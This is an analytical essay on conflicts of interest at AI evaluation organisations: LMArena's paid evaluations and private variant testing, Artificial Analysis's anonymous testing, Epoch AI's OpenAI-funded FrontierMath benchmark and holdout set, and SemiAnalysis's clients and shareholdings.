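### From university project to paid service

Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang started the Arena ranking in 2023 as researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Grants and donations paid for it at first, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. They turned it into a company in April 2025. In the founding announcement, Arena said it had not fully worked out its business model but knew that AI companies wanted "neutral and reliable evaluation services". A month later it announced $100 million in seed funding.

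LMArena launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025. It offered developers and other businesses detailed evaluations based on visitors' votes, along with samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) reported that the service's annualized revenue had reached $30 million by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. The company raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

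*AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers. Anthropic has supplied models for visitors to compare, but that does not make it a customer. None of the funding announcements separates revenue from developers and revenue from other businesses, so outsiders cannot tell how much Arena would lose if its largest developer customer left.

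Arena could lose that money quickly. Sacra, an investment research firm, says customers pay for the number of contests, votes and prompts they use, and Angelopoulos has acknowledged that the income does not recur the way subscription income does. He also said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which sell human feedback that developers use to improve their models. A developer can therefore buy help improving its models from the company that ranks them. Credit rating agencies did something similar when they charged issuers for consultations before the rating.

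Some of Arena's owners have stakes in the companies it ranks. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the October funding round. Lightspeed is also an investor in Anthropic, and Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI. Neither firm has an obvious way to change a vote, but if the board discusses limits on private testing, some of its members will have a financial interest in the decision.

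When it launched the paid service, LMArena promised to evaluate all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". The announcement did not describe any separation between the staff who sell evaluations and the staff who run the ranking, or any outside check on the promise.

### The case against Arena

The most serious criticism of the ranking predates the paid service. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that a few large developers had advantages that other developers barely knew about. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere and a ninth was affiliated with the Allen Institute for AI, and Arena ranks models from both. The authors disclosed that some of them had submitted models, and that the study began when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. The changes they recommended would probably have helped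 Cohere, which is a reason to check their figures, as Arena did.

The study combined records of about 2 million contests with the leaderboard's history from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena removes private models from the data it releases. To find them, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. Models sometimes give the wrong answer, so the counts of private models are estimates.

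"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. The start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Meta's total might have been less extreme in a period when it had no major release.

A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score is shopping for a rating, and this inflates the score just as choosing the highest of several ratings does for a bond. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker model family overtook a stronger one because its developer could choose among several variants while its rival submitted only one.

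The paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain. In the main text, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, but a summary of the same section gives about 100 points for ten variants. If scores are normally distributed, the gain from testing 20 variants should be about a fifth larger than the gain from testing ten, so the two figures cannot come from the same simulation.

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They then submitted different versions of a larger model, all of which Cohere had considered good enough to release. The lowest and highest scores were 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models fell between them.

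Private tests give a developer data as well as scores. A developer that hosts its own model sees every request visitors send to it. If someone else hosted the model, its developer could ask Arena for only 20% of that data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with a highest figure of 3.3% for Reka.

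To find out how much such data helps, they trained three versions of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data. They then compared these with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena's visitors, and on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
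| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The data more than doubled the win rate but did not improve the model's general knowledge. Part of the advantage may come from repetition, since 7.3% of the requests in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. But the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o rather than human voters, so the experiment shows only that Arena data helps on a test resembling Arena.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. If visitors' requests change over time, a retired model's score reflects contests that no longer resemble current ones. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the ranking of all of them.

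### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of these findings, though some of the disagreements are only about definitions. Arena put open models' share of the leaderboard at 40.9% and accused Singh and colleagues of reporting only 8.8%. The lower figure covers fully open-source models, whose developers publish more than the finished model. Adding open-weight models brings the paper's total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

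Arena also denied giving anyone preferential treatment. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as its systems could handle, that large developers submitted more because they made more, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. It pointed to a public policy on unreleased models dating from March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear and may have favoured developers who already knew.

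The main dispute is over how much a developer gains by choosing its best score. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena fairly objected that the original simulation drew scores from a normal distribution, so the result depended on the spread the researchers chose. The paper now describes a simulation that generates contests and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them, and the 100-point figure in its summary is probably left over from the earlier version.

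Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports this estimate. A score from 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. But Arena requires only 1,000 votes before it reports a result, and with that many votes the gain would be about 1.7 times as large.

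An 11-point lead means almost nothing about quality, since the leader would win only about 51.6% of contests. But a small gap can still affect rank. Cohere's two identical models scored 17 points apart, with four competitors between them. Arena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlapped. That is true but does not answer the criticism, because a developer that can choose between the scores can gain rank even if the difference is due to chance.

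Arena also argued that fresh votes after release remove the effect of luck. They do, but the effect fades slowly if Arena pools them with the earlier votes. An 11-point advantage would still be about 7 points after 2,000 fresh votes, and about 1 point after 27,000.

Real variants differ, so a developer may choose one that visitors consistently prefer, and that advantage will remain however many new votes are collected. Arena sees nothing wrong with this because it considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable if visitors' preferences are a good guide to quality, but Meta's Llama 4 entry shows how the two can diverge. Meta submitted an experimental version of its Maverick model that it had customised to appeal to voters, and released a different version to the public. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said that Meta should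 have made this clearer. Arena also added the public version to the leaderboard. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta in its abstract, but adds that the developer with 27 private variants took second place with the one it published.

### What Arena changed and what it kept

Arena has since tightened its rules on special versions. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score on launch day, before general release, to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Developers must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

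Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), an earlier version of the rules dated 30 April, let a developer choose a system prompt (standing instructions for the model) when Arena tested a public model. A developer could have used the prompt to ask for the style of answer that voters like. The current policy omits that permission.

Arena now publishes a list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues recommended. It typically gives public models an equal chance of appearing, though it still adjusts for "overall user experience", and it reweights the votes to prevent these choices from biasing the scores. Reweighting corrects for how often models are compared, but it cannot make up for comparisons that never took place, such as those involving a retired model's answers to this month's requests.

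Arena did not adopt the two recommendations that would have done most to stop developers from choosing their best score. Singh and colleagues had recommended that Arena publish the score of every variant and limit each developer to a fixed number of variants, such as three at once. Arena still lets developers test several variants and reports the results privately. Developers can withdraw an unreleased model before the test is finished, but not a public one. When a privately tested model becomes public, Arena marks its score as preliminary until there are "enough" fresh votes. In its 2025 reply, Arena had promised to do this only for developers that tested more than ten variants at once, but it had set the threshold at 2,000 votes.

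Private testing is useful because it may reveal a fault to the developer before the public encounters it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on Arena under the codename "summit" before releasing it. Publishing every variant's score after launch would preserve most of that benefit. Polymarket pays out on Arena's ranking, so anyone who knows a private result before launch has an advantage over other traders. Publishing the scores would reduce that problem too.

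### What the study does not show about payment

Singh and colleagues found unequal access to private testing and data, but did not examine contracts or fees. Their data end in April 2025, the month Arena became a company and five months before it launched AI Evaluations. In its coverage of the January funding round, TechCrunch reported that Arena formed partnerships with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic when it started pursuing revenue, and that Singh and colleagues accused it of helping those companies game the ranking. Even if the partnerships had a commercial purpose, that would not show that anyone paid for an advantage.

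Arena's dependence on access to models more likely explains what happened before the service began. Arena needed famous models to attract visitors, and many models were available on the site for free. It was hard to refuse a large developer that asked to test another ten variants. Singh and colleagues suggest that the problems may have grown gradually out of concessions to large developers.

Payment makes those concessions harder to reverse. In early 2025, a limit of three private variants would have lost Arena some goodwill. If developers now pay for such tests by volume, as Sacra's description implies, a limit would also cut Arena's revenue, because a developer testing 27 variants would pay much more than one testing three. Arena could still adopt the limit to protect its reputation. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) reports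 an interview in which Angelopoulos presented independence as essential to the business. But Mathis and colleagues' model of credit ratings suggests that concern for reputation restrains a rater only when enough of its income comes from elsewhere, and Arena's main product is the source of the conflict.

### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis measures the ability, speed and price of AI models, and compares the cloud services and chips that run them. Version 5.0.1 of its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, combined nine evaluations covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Anyone can read the index for free.

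Artificial Analysis sells reports, data, workshops, advice and custom tests to businesses that use AI. On its page for business customers, it also invites developers to ask about "private benchmarking and launch support". Its income therefore comes both from businesses that rely on its rankings and from developers it ranks. Having both kinds of customer should make it easier to displease one developer, but the company does not say on that page how much each group pays. Its website lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic among the organisations that cite its work, which does not mean they are customers.

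Testing is becoming more expensive because models that reason at length before answering produce far more text. The rising cost makes independent tests difficult for start-ups and universities, as *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reported from Artificial Analysis's own budgets. A free index needs another source of money, and developers' fees become more tempting as its costs rise. Higher costs also mean that fewer outsiders can afford to repeat the tests.

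Artificial Analysis buys access to models anonymously so that it gets what an ordinary customer would get, an unusual protection against special versions. If a developer knew which account belonged to the tester, it could send that account's requests to a stronger model or a faster server. The company's founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, discuss this "mystery shopper" policy in the interview *Artificial Analysis: The Independent Ratings Agency of AI*. The policy would have caught a substitution like Meta's without relying on Meta's word.

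Frequent measurement also makes it harder to cheat on speed. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis repeats its speed tests every six hours, with many requests at once. To cheat, a supplier would have to recognise the tester's account and give it faster service day after day.

But a tester can buy access anonymously only once a model is on sale. Before then the developer has to provide access, so a score published on launch day may depend on an arrangement with the developer. The tester can guard against this by repeating the test anonymously soon after launch and publishing any difference. Anonymity also doesn't stop a developer from training its model for the test. Private benchmarking can make this easier if it shows the developer which kinds of question its model loses points on. The same worry arises with FrontierMath, a mathematics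 benchmark that OpenAI paid for.

The policy guards against deception by developers, but the conflict of interest lies in the rater's own choices. Suppose one model scores 80 in coding and 60 in science, and another scores 60 and 80. They tie if the tests have equal weight, but the first wins by 72 to 68 if coding counts for 60% of the index. Artificial Analysis has to make such choices whenever it revises the index, often for good reasons. Before the fourth version, its founders planned to drop tests that had become too easy and add a measure of how often models invent facts. A developer that regularly talks to the company about private tests has more chances to argue for changes that suit it, which is the kind of influence *The Benchmark Ceiling* describes.

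### How the two compare

| | Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Source of public scores | Visitors' votes on unnamed models | Tests the company runs |
| What developers can buy | Evaluations from visitors' votes, with samples of feedback | Private benchmarking and launch support |
| Other products | Evaluations for businesses that use AI | Subscriptions, data, advice and custom tests |
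| Main choices that affect rank | Which models meet, how often, and how many variants a developer can try | Which tests count, and for how much |
| Protection against special versions | Written confirmation, and removal if the models differ | Anonymous purchase of access |

Arena's staff would find it harder to favour a customer by changing a score, because thousands of strangers supply the votes without knowing whose model they are judging. Artificial Analysis's staff set and run the tests themselves, so readers have to trust them more. But Arena's conflict of interest seems more direct, because it sells developers the same kind of feedback that determines their rank and lets them keep unsuccessful attempts private. Artificial Analysis has drawn less criticism, but that should not count for much in its favour because there is less evidence about it.

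No evidence so far shows that paying either company changed a developer's rank. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that Google had the first two places on Arena and xAI the third, and both companies buy Arena's evaluations. But developers with strong models can also afford the most testing, so customers would appear near the top even if the ranking were perfectly fair. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* reports that Anthropic's Claude led Arena's expert rankings for law and medicine, although Roof and Drew do not name Anthropic among the paying customers.

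A proper test would resemble Jiang and colleagues' comparison of Moody's and S&P. Researchers would need to know when each developer became a customer of a leaderboard company, to see whether its models then rose on that company's leaderboard but not elsewhere. Even then they would have to separate favouritism from improvement, because a developer that buys feedback from Arena's visitors should get better at pleasing them. For Arena, they would also need the scores of the private variants. Arena publishes its ranking software and part of its data so that outsiders can check the leaderboard, but they cannot check how many variants a developer tried before the one that appears there.

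## Epoch AI and the benchmark OpenAI paid for

Arena and Artificial Analysis sell developers extra tests alongside their public rankings. OpenAI went further by paying Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that tracks AI progress, to write a new test. The benchmark, FrontierMath, contains several hundred difficult mathematics problems, and Epoch uses it to score models from OpenAI and its rivals.

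A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The answer is short, often a single whole number, so a computer can mark it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lets a model reason at length and run its own code, but counts only the final answer. This makes marking easy and objective, but it also means that a model with access to the answer key can get full marks without solving the problems.

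### How the funding came to light

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, as Epoch explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to publicly reveal who was paying. Epoch asked for permission before launching the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI did not agree until shortly before announcing its o3 model in December.

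The November paper therefore presented FrontierMath without mentioning OpenAI. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark, and the best existing models solved at most about 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2%. The same day, Epoch added a note to the paper thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The note did not disclose that OpenAI had many of the problems and their solutions.

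In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing that role earlier, as Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

In its clarification, Epoch AI acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, even if it could not name the company publicly. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch had told only the contributors who explicitly asked. OpenAI was responsible for insisting on public secrecy and Epoch for accepting it, but Epoch alone chose not to tell most contributors.

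### What OpenAI owned and could see

OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else. OpenAI later commissioned 50 harder problems, called Tier 4, to supplement the original Tiers 1–3.

Epoch has published a few problems from each set as examples. For the rest, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact terms of access:

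| | Private problems | OpenAI has the problem | OpenAI has the solution | Epoch withholds the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 |

The last column is the holdout set, the part of the test whose solutions the funder does not have. If a developer trains a model on the solutions it has, the model should do much better on those problems than on the held-out ones, and Epoch can detect the difference without trusting the developer.

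The Tier 4 holdout gives better protection because Epoch withholds the problems as well as the solutions. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI could in principle hire mathematicians to solve the held-out problems, or train its models on similar ones. Tier 4 secrecy is still imperfect, because testing an OpenAI model means sending the questions to OpenAI's servers. To guard against this kind of leak, Epoch tested a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on another company's machines.

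Besiroglu's apology mentioned a holdout set that allowed independent checks, but that set was not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that Epoch was still developing the set and could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

Until then, readers had to rely on a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, also said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. A written contract would have given Epoch a stronger legal claim if OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders still could not have checked the training data. OpenAI could also have violated it by accident, if copies of the problems had ended up in a large training dataset.

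A promise not to train on the problems also allows other uses. A developer can test several versions of a model on them and keep the best scorer, much as Arena's private tests allow. It can also use the problems to check its training methods. One critic in the discussion of *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* asked whether OpenAI had used them to validate a process reward model, a system that grades each step of another model's reasoning. Neither use would put a FrontierMath problem into the training data, but both could raise the score. If accurate, McAleese's statement would rule out both uses, but the verbal agreement as Besiroglu described it would not.

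### The gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch's

Epoch published its own results for o3 on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reported a score of about 10%, compared with the 25.2% OpenAI had announced.

In a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer noted that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini had each already included a lower score of 10% or less alongside a higher one of 25% or more. He did not know what produced the higher scores but was fairly sure the public could not get them from the models. For o3-mini at its high setting, OpenAI reported 32% when the model could run code, while Epoch measured 11%.

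Epoch suggested three innocent reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and manages its attempts. It may have let the model use more computing power on each problem. OpenAI had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means o3 solved about 45. If the later set contains all 180 and o3 had solved none of the other 110, it would still have scored about 15%.

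The two companies had also tested different models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released model for cost and usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Together, these explanations could easily account for the gap without any cheating. But they also mean OpenAI advertised a score its customers could not reproduce. Meta's use of a special version of Llama 4 on Arena created a similar problem.

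Epoch's result is some evidence against the crudest kind of cheating. If OpenAI had trained the released o3 to memorise the answers OpenAI held, the model should have solved far more than one problem in ten. The result is weaker evidence about the December version, which Epoch did not test.

### Results on the held-out problems

Glazer had promised an "airtight" test of o3 on problems that OpenAI had never seen. Montti reported in Search Engine Journal that Epoch would choose them at random from a larger set, which should make them about as hard as the others. The 10% score does not provide that test, because it combines problems whose solutions OpenAI had with problems whose solutions it lacked. Epoch has published separate scores for later models, including GPT-5.2 Pro in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*:

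| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score where Epoch withholds them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch correctly described the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting", but the model scored so much higher on the held-out Tier 4 problems that they are probably easier. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems that model solved came from the 20 held-out ones. If those problems are easier, a model could benefit from inside knowledge and still score lower on the problems OpenAI has. Comparing OpenAI's models with Google's or Anthropic's on both groups of problems would be more informative. If OpenAI had gained nothing from its access, the difference in scores between the two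 groups should be about the same for all three companies.

In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did do better where OpenAI has the solutions, by 10 percentage points. Epoch says this is not statistically significant, and a rough calculation agrees. With 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 237 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 53) ≈ 0.075

or 7.5 percentage points. The gap would need to reach about 15 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The holdout set would therefore reveal wholesale copying of answers, but it could easily miss an advantage of five or ten points.

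Errors in the benchmark accidentally provided another way to check whether models had memorised its answers. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A model that had memorised a faulty answer key would have lost points when Epoch corrected the key. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores instead rose across the board and the rankings stayed broadly similar.

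These errors probably distorted FrontierMath scores more than OpenAI's access did. When Epoch AI published an earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and conservatively assumed a 10% error rate. Because the problems are kept secret to stop models from learning the answers, outside mathematicians can't check them for mistakes.

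### Who pays Epoch now

Epoch raised $10.3 million from donors and clients in 2025 and spent about $5 million, according to its annual impact report (Epoch AI, 2026). It had 21 full-time staff and carried out 13 commissioned projects.

Most of the money comes from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient in October 2026. Coefficient's listed grants since 2022 add up to about $47.8 million, or roughly 95% of the donations for which the page gives an amount. Losing Coefficient's support would hurt Epoch more than losing any single developer's business. Coefficient has good reason to want accurate figures, because it uses Epoch's estimates to judge how soon powerful AI will arrive, and that judgment affects its grants. But Epoch would still find it hard to replace the money if its findings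 disappointed Coefficient.

Epoch's paying clients include several of the developers whose models it scores:

- OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and in 2026 for an audit of its data and for access to a newer benchmark.
- Google DeepMind has paid for evaluations of its models and for research reports. One of these projects developed a way to combine scores from different benchmarks, which helped Epoch launch its own index of model ability.
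- xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model.
- Anthropic paid for a small pilot of a new benchmark in 2024.

The page does not list how much any client paid, and Epoch may leave out projects worth less than $30,000. The donations dated 2025 add up to almost $10 million, so paid work was probably a small part of that year's total, although Epoch may not count every grant in the year it lists. Publishing the amounts would settle the question and show whether OpenAI is a minor client or accounts for most of Epoch's income from developers.

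Epoch also sells advice to investors. Its clients have included the hedge fund Bridgewater and the investment firm Sequoia Capital. For a regular fee, customers can get answers within 24 hours, analysis of new models and forecasts of the AI market, according to Epoch AI's *Work with our experts*. Epoch also offers to monitor data centres not yet in its public database. This user-pays income creates a separate conflict of interest, because Epoch exists to inform the public but has to decide how much information to sell privately before making it public.

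Epoch also owns shares in AI and semiconductor companies as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that any gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. That is a sensible hedge, but it gives Epoch a financial interest in the industry whose growth it forecasts. In 2025 Google DeepMind commissioned an Epoch report on AI in 2030, which found that the obstacles to continued growth could probably be overcome. That conclusion may well be right, but it suited both the client and Epoch's investments, and readers should know about both interests.

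### The rules for accepting work

Epoch publishes six questions that it asks before taking on a client:

1. Will the client make important decisions that affect the course of AI?
2. Will the project improve Epoch's understanding of AI?
3. Will Epoch be able to release the work publicly?
4. Will Epoch have full editorial independence over anything it can publish?
5. Can Epoch learn from the client?
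6. Is the price at least as high as an industry consultant would charge?

The list that Epoch AI published in June 2025 did not include the fourth question, which is the most important one for a rater because it should stop a client from changing or suppressing an unwelcome finding. But the question covers only work that Epoch can publish, so it doesn't apply to private advice for an investment firm. Epoch prefers public release but allows exceptions. Editorial independence also doesn't stop a client from influencing the public debate by paying Epoch to study subjects that suit it.

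The rules worked in the xAI evaluation. xAI paid Epoch and gave it computing credits, but Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and committed to publishing the result whatever it was. Grok 4 solved one of 48 Tier 4 problems (2%). Network errors affected eight of the problems, and Epoch generally counted those as wrong. xAI could have argued against publishing such a poor result, but Epoch published it and explained the errors.

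In June 2025 Epoch also promised to own its future benchmarks, give all AI companies equal access to them, and disclose their funders to every contributor. These promises did not cover Tier 4, which Epoch released the following month, when OpenAI was still the only developer with access.

Epoch's next mathematics benchmark followed the new rules. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, helped fund it, and Epoch alone owns it. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed answer works. Epoch sells access to the verifiers and promises, in its *FrontierMath* announcement, not to give any company exclusive rights. If a verifier accepts an answer, the buyer must tell Epoch and the mathematician who proposed the problem.

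This design avoids much of the earlier trouble because there is no secret answer key for a funder to see. A developer with a verifier can still make more attempts than rivals without one, though they can buy one too. When the full benchmark launched in July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. If that continues, all the fees will come from one developer, even though Epoch offers every developer the same terms.

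In June 2025, Epoch was undecided about testing unreleased models because it feared that confidentiality agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned. By 2026, it was testing GPT-5.4 before release. Early access lets Epoch publish sooner but makes it more dependent on OpenAI's goodwill.

### Did FrontierMath need OpenAI's money?

Epoch's defence is that good benchmarks are expensive. It had to pay specialists to write original problems and others to check them, and OpenAI contributed technical expertise as well as money. Epoch had also approached other funders first. If nobody had paid, the public would not have had a useful measure of how quickly AI was improving at mathematics.

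Jason Rute, an AI researcher, made a related point in *Open open benchmarks* (Ericson and Rute, 2025), a discussion among mathematicians. Google had two mathematics benchmarks of its own that it showed to nobody. Compared with those, a test that OpenAI owned but Epoch could run on any model was a gain for everyone else. Rute also asked why people who had trusted OpenAI not to train on public benchmarks should stop trusting it over this one. (He acknowledged that, as an AI researcher, he had conflicts of interest himself.)

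The defence justifies taking OpenAI's money, but not the terms that came with it. Epoch could have accepted the same fee and named the funder at launch, kept ownership, or finished the holdout set before OpenAI announced a score. OpenAI might have refused some of these terms, but Besiroglu later said that Epoch should have pushed harder for transparency. Rute noted another source of money, the trading firm XTX, which was paying mathematicians to write similar benchmarks and had a $9 million fund for such work. A mix of grants and non-exclusive fees has since paid for Open Problems, a benchmark of this kind, although Epoch was better known by then and probably had more bargaining power.

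### Which harm occurred

The evidence for a biased score is weak. Epoch marks answers with a program, so it had little opportunity to favour OpenAI, and the held-out results show no sign of large-scale cheating. OpenAI's original score for o3 is less certain because the company ran that test itself. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Fortune that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". His complaint has some merit because OpenAI compared a score that ordinary users could not reproduce with much lower scores for earlier models. But OpenAI could have made the same comparison with a benchmark it had not paid for.

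OpenAI had better access to FrontierMath than its rivals did, and Epoch still discloses this. OpenAI could test its models on most of the benchmark at any time, while its rivals had to wait for Epoch to test theirs. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much this helped. The advantage was probably small, because OpenAI could hire mathematicians to write more problems, but rivals had no way to get the same access.

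The best-documented harm is the loss of trust. Sevilla wrote that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath results. People went on using the benchmark, so the economist Paul Romer was premature in describing the episode as "the collapse of Frontier Math" in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) republishes the scores with a statement of OpenAI's funding and access, which the first readers were not given.

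The mathematicians had the clearest grievance, because some had contributed their time and reputations without knowing whom they were helping. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had told the journal *Science* that it would be "game over for mathematicians" if AI could get anywhere on the problems. After OpenAI announced its score and the funding came to light, he said he had been "tricked" and called it a publicity stunt. Holding back some of the solutions could not have prevented this grievance, but if Epoch had told him in 2024 that an AI company was paying, he could have decided whether to give the quote.

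## Paid forecasts by analysts with clients and investments: SemiAnalysis

Advising investors is a sideline for Epoch AI but the main business of the research company SemiAnalysis. Dylan Patel founded SemiAnalysis in 2020 to write about computer chips. It now forecasts how many AI chips manufacturers will ship, how quickly companies will build data centres and what it will cost to run AI models. Chipmakers, cloud companies and investment funds use these forecasts to decide where to invest.

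Readers and clients pay for SemiAnalysis's work, so it should be freer to criticise a chipmaker than a rater that depends on that chipmaker's fees. But many of the companies it covers are also clients, and Patel owns shares in about 20 start-ups.

### What SemiAnalysis sells

SemiAnalysis says its best-known product, a newsletter, has more than 318,000 subscribers. Wallstreetcn's *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026), drawing on a profile of Patel in the technology publication The Information, reported that most subscribers read it free and a minority pay $500 a year for access to every article. SemiAnalysis expected revenue of more than $100 million in 2026, up from $20 million in 2025. Even if one in ten subscribers paid full price, the newsletter would bring in only about $16 million a year.

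Most of the money therefore has to come from larger clients. They buy industry models, which are detailed datasets and forecasts of chip shipments, data centres and costs. The buyers include the biggest cloud companies, newer "neoclouds" that rent out AI chips, hedge funds and government agencies. Stock market investors can buy Core Research, a series of weekly and occasional reports in which SemiAnalysis says it picks out the implications for companies and models what drives their earnings. Private equity and venture capital firms also hire SemiAnalysis to examine a technology before they invest in it.

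SemiAnalysis also publishes ratings. ClusterMAX grades cloud companies that rent out AI chips, and InferenceX measures how well different chips run AI models. The attention these ratings attract helps SemiAnalysis sell its other products. At Nvidia's developer conference in March 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang spent five minutes on a slide about InferenceX, in which Nvidia's chips had received top marks.

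SemiAnalysis is also moving closer to finance. In a job advertisement, it estimated that AI would need $11 trillion of capital spending through 2029, about $7 trillion of it borrowed, and said it was building a team to forecast where the money would come from. The new hire will judge which investors might want a particular financing and on what terms. Investment banks do similar work for the companies whose shares and bonds they sell.

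### Clients and shareholdings

Patel has said that every major company in the world pays for SemiAnalysis's data and reports. He meant this as proof of their quality, but it also means that SemiAnalysis takes money from companies it judges. Nvidia's internal teams are among the clients. SemiAnalysis can afford to lose any chipmaker as a client if none supplies more than a few per cent of its revenue, but it has not published how much each one supplies.

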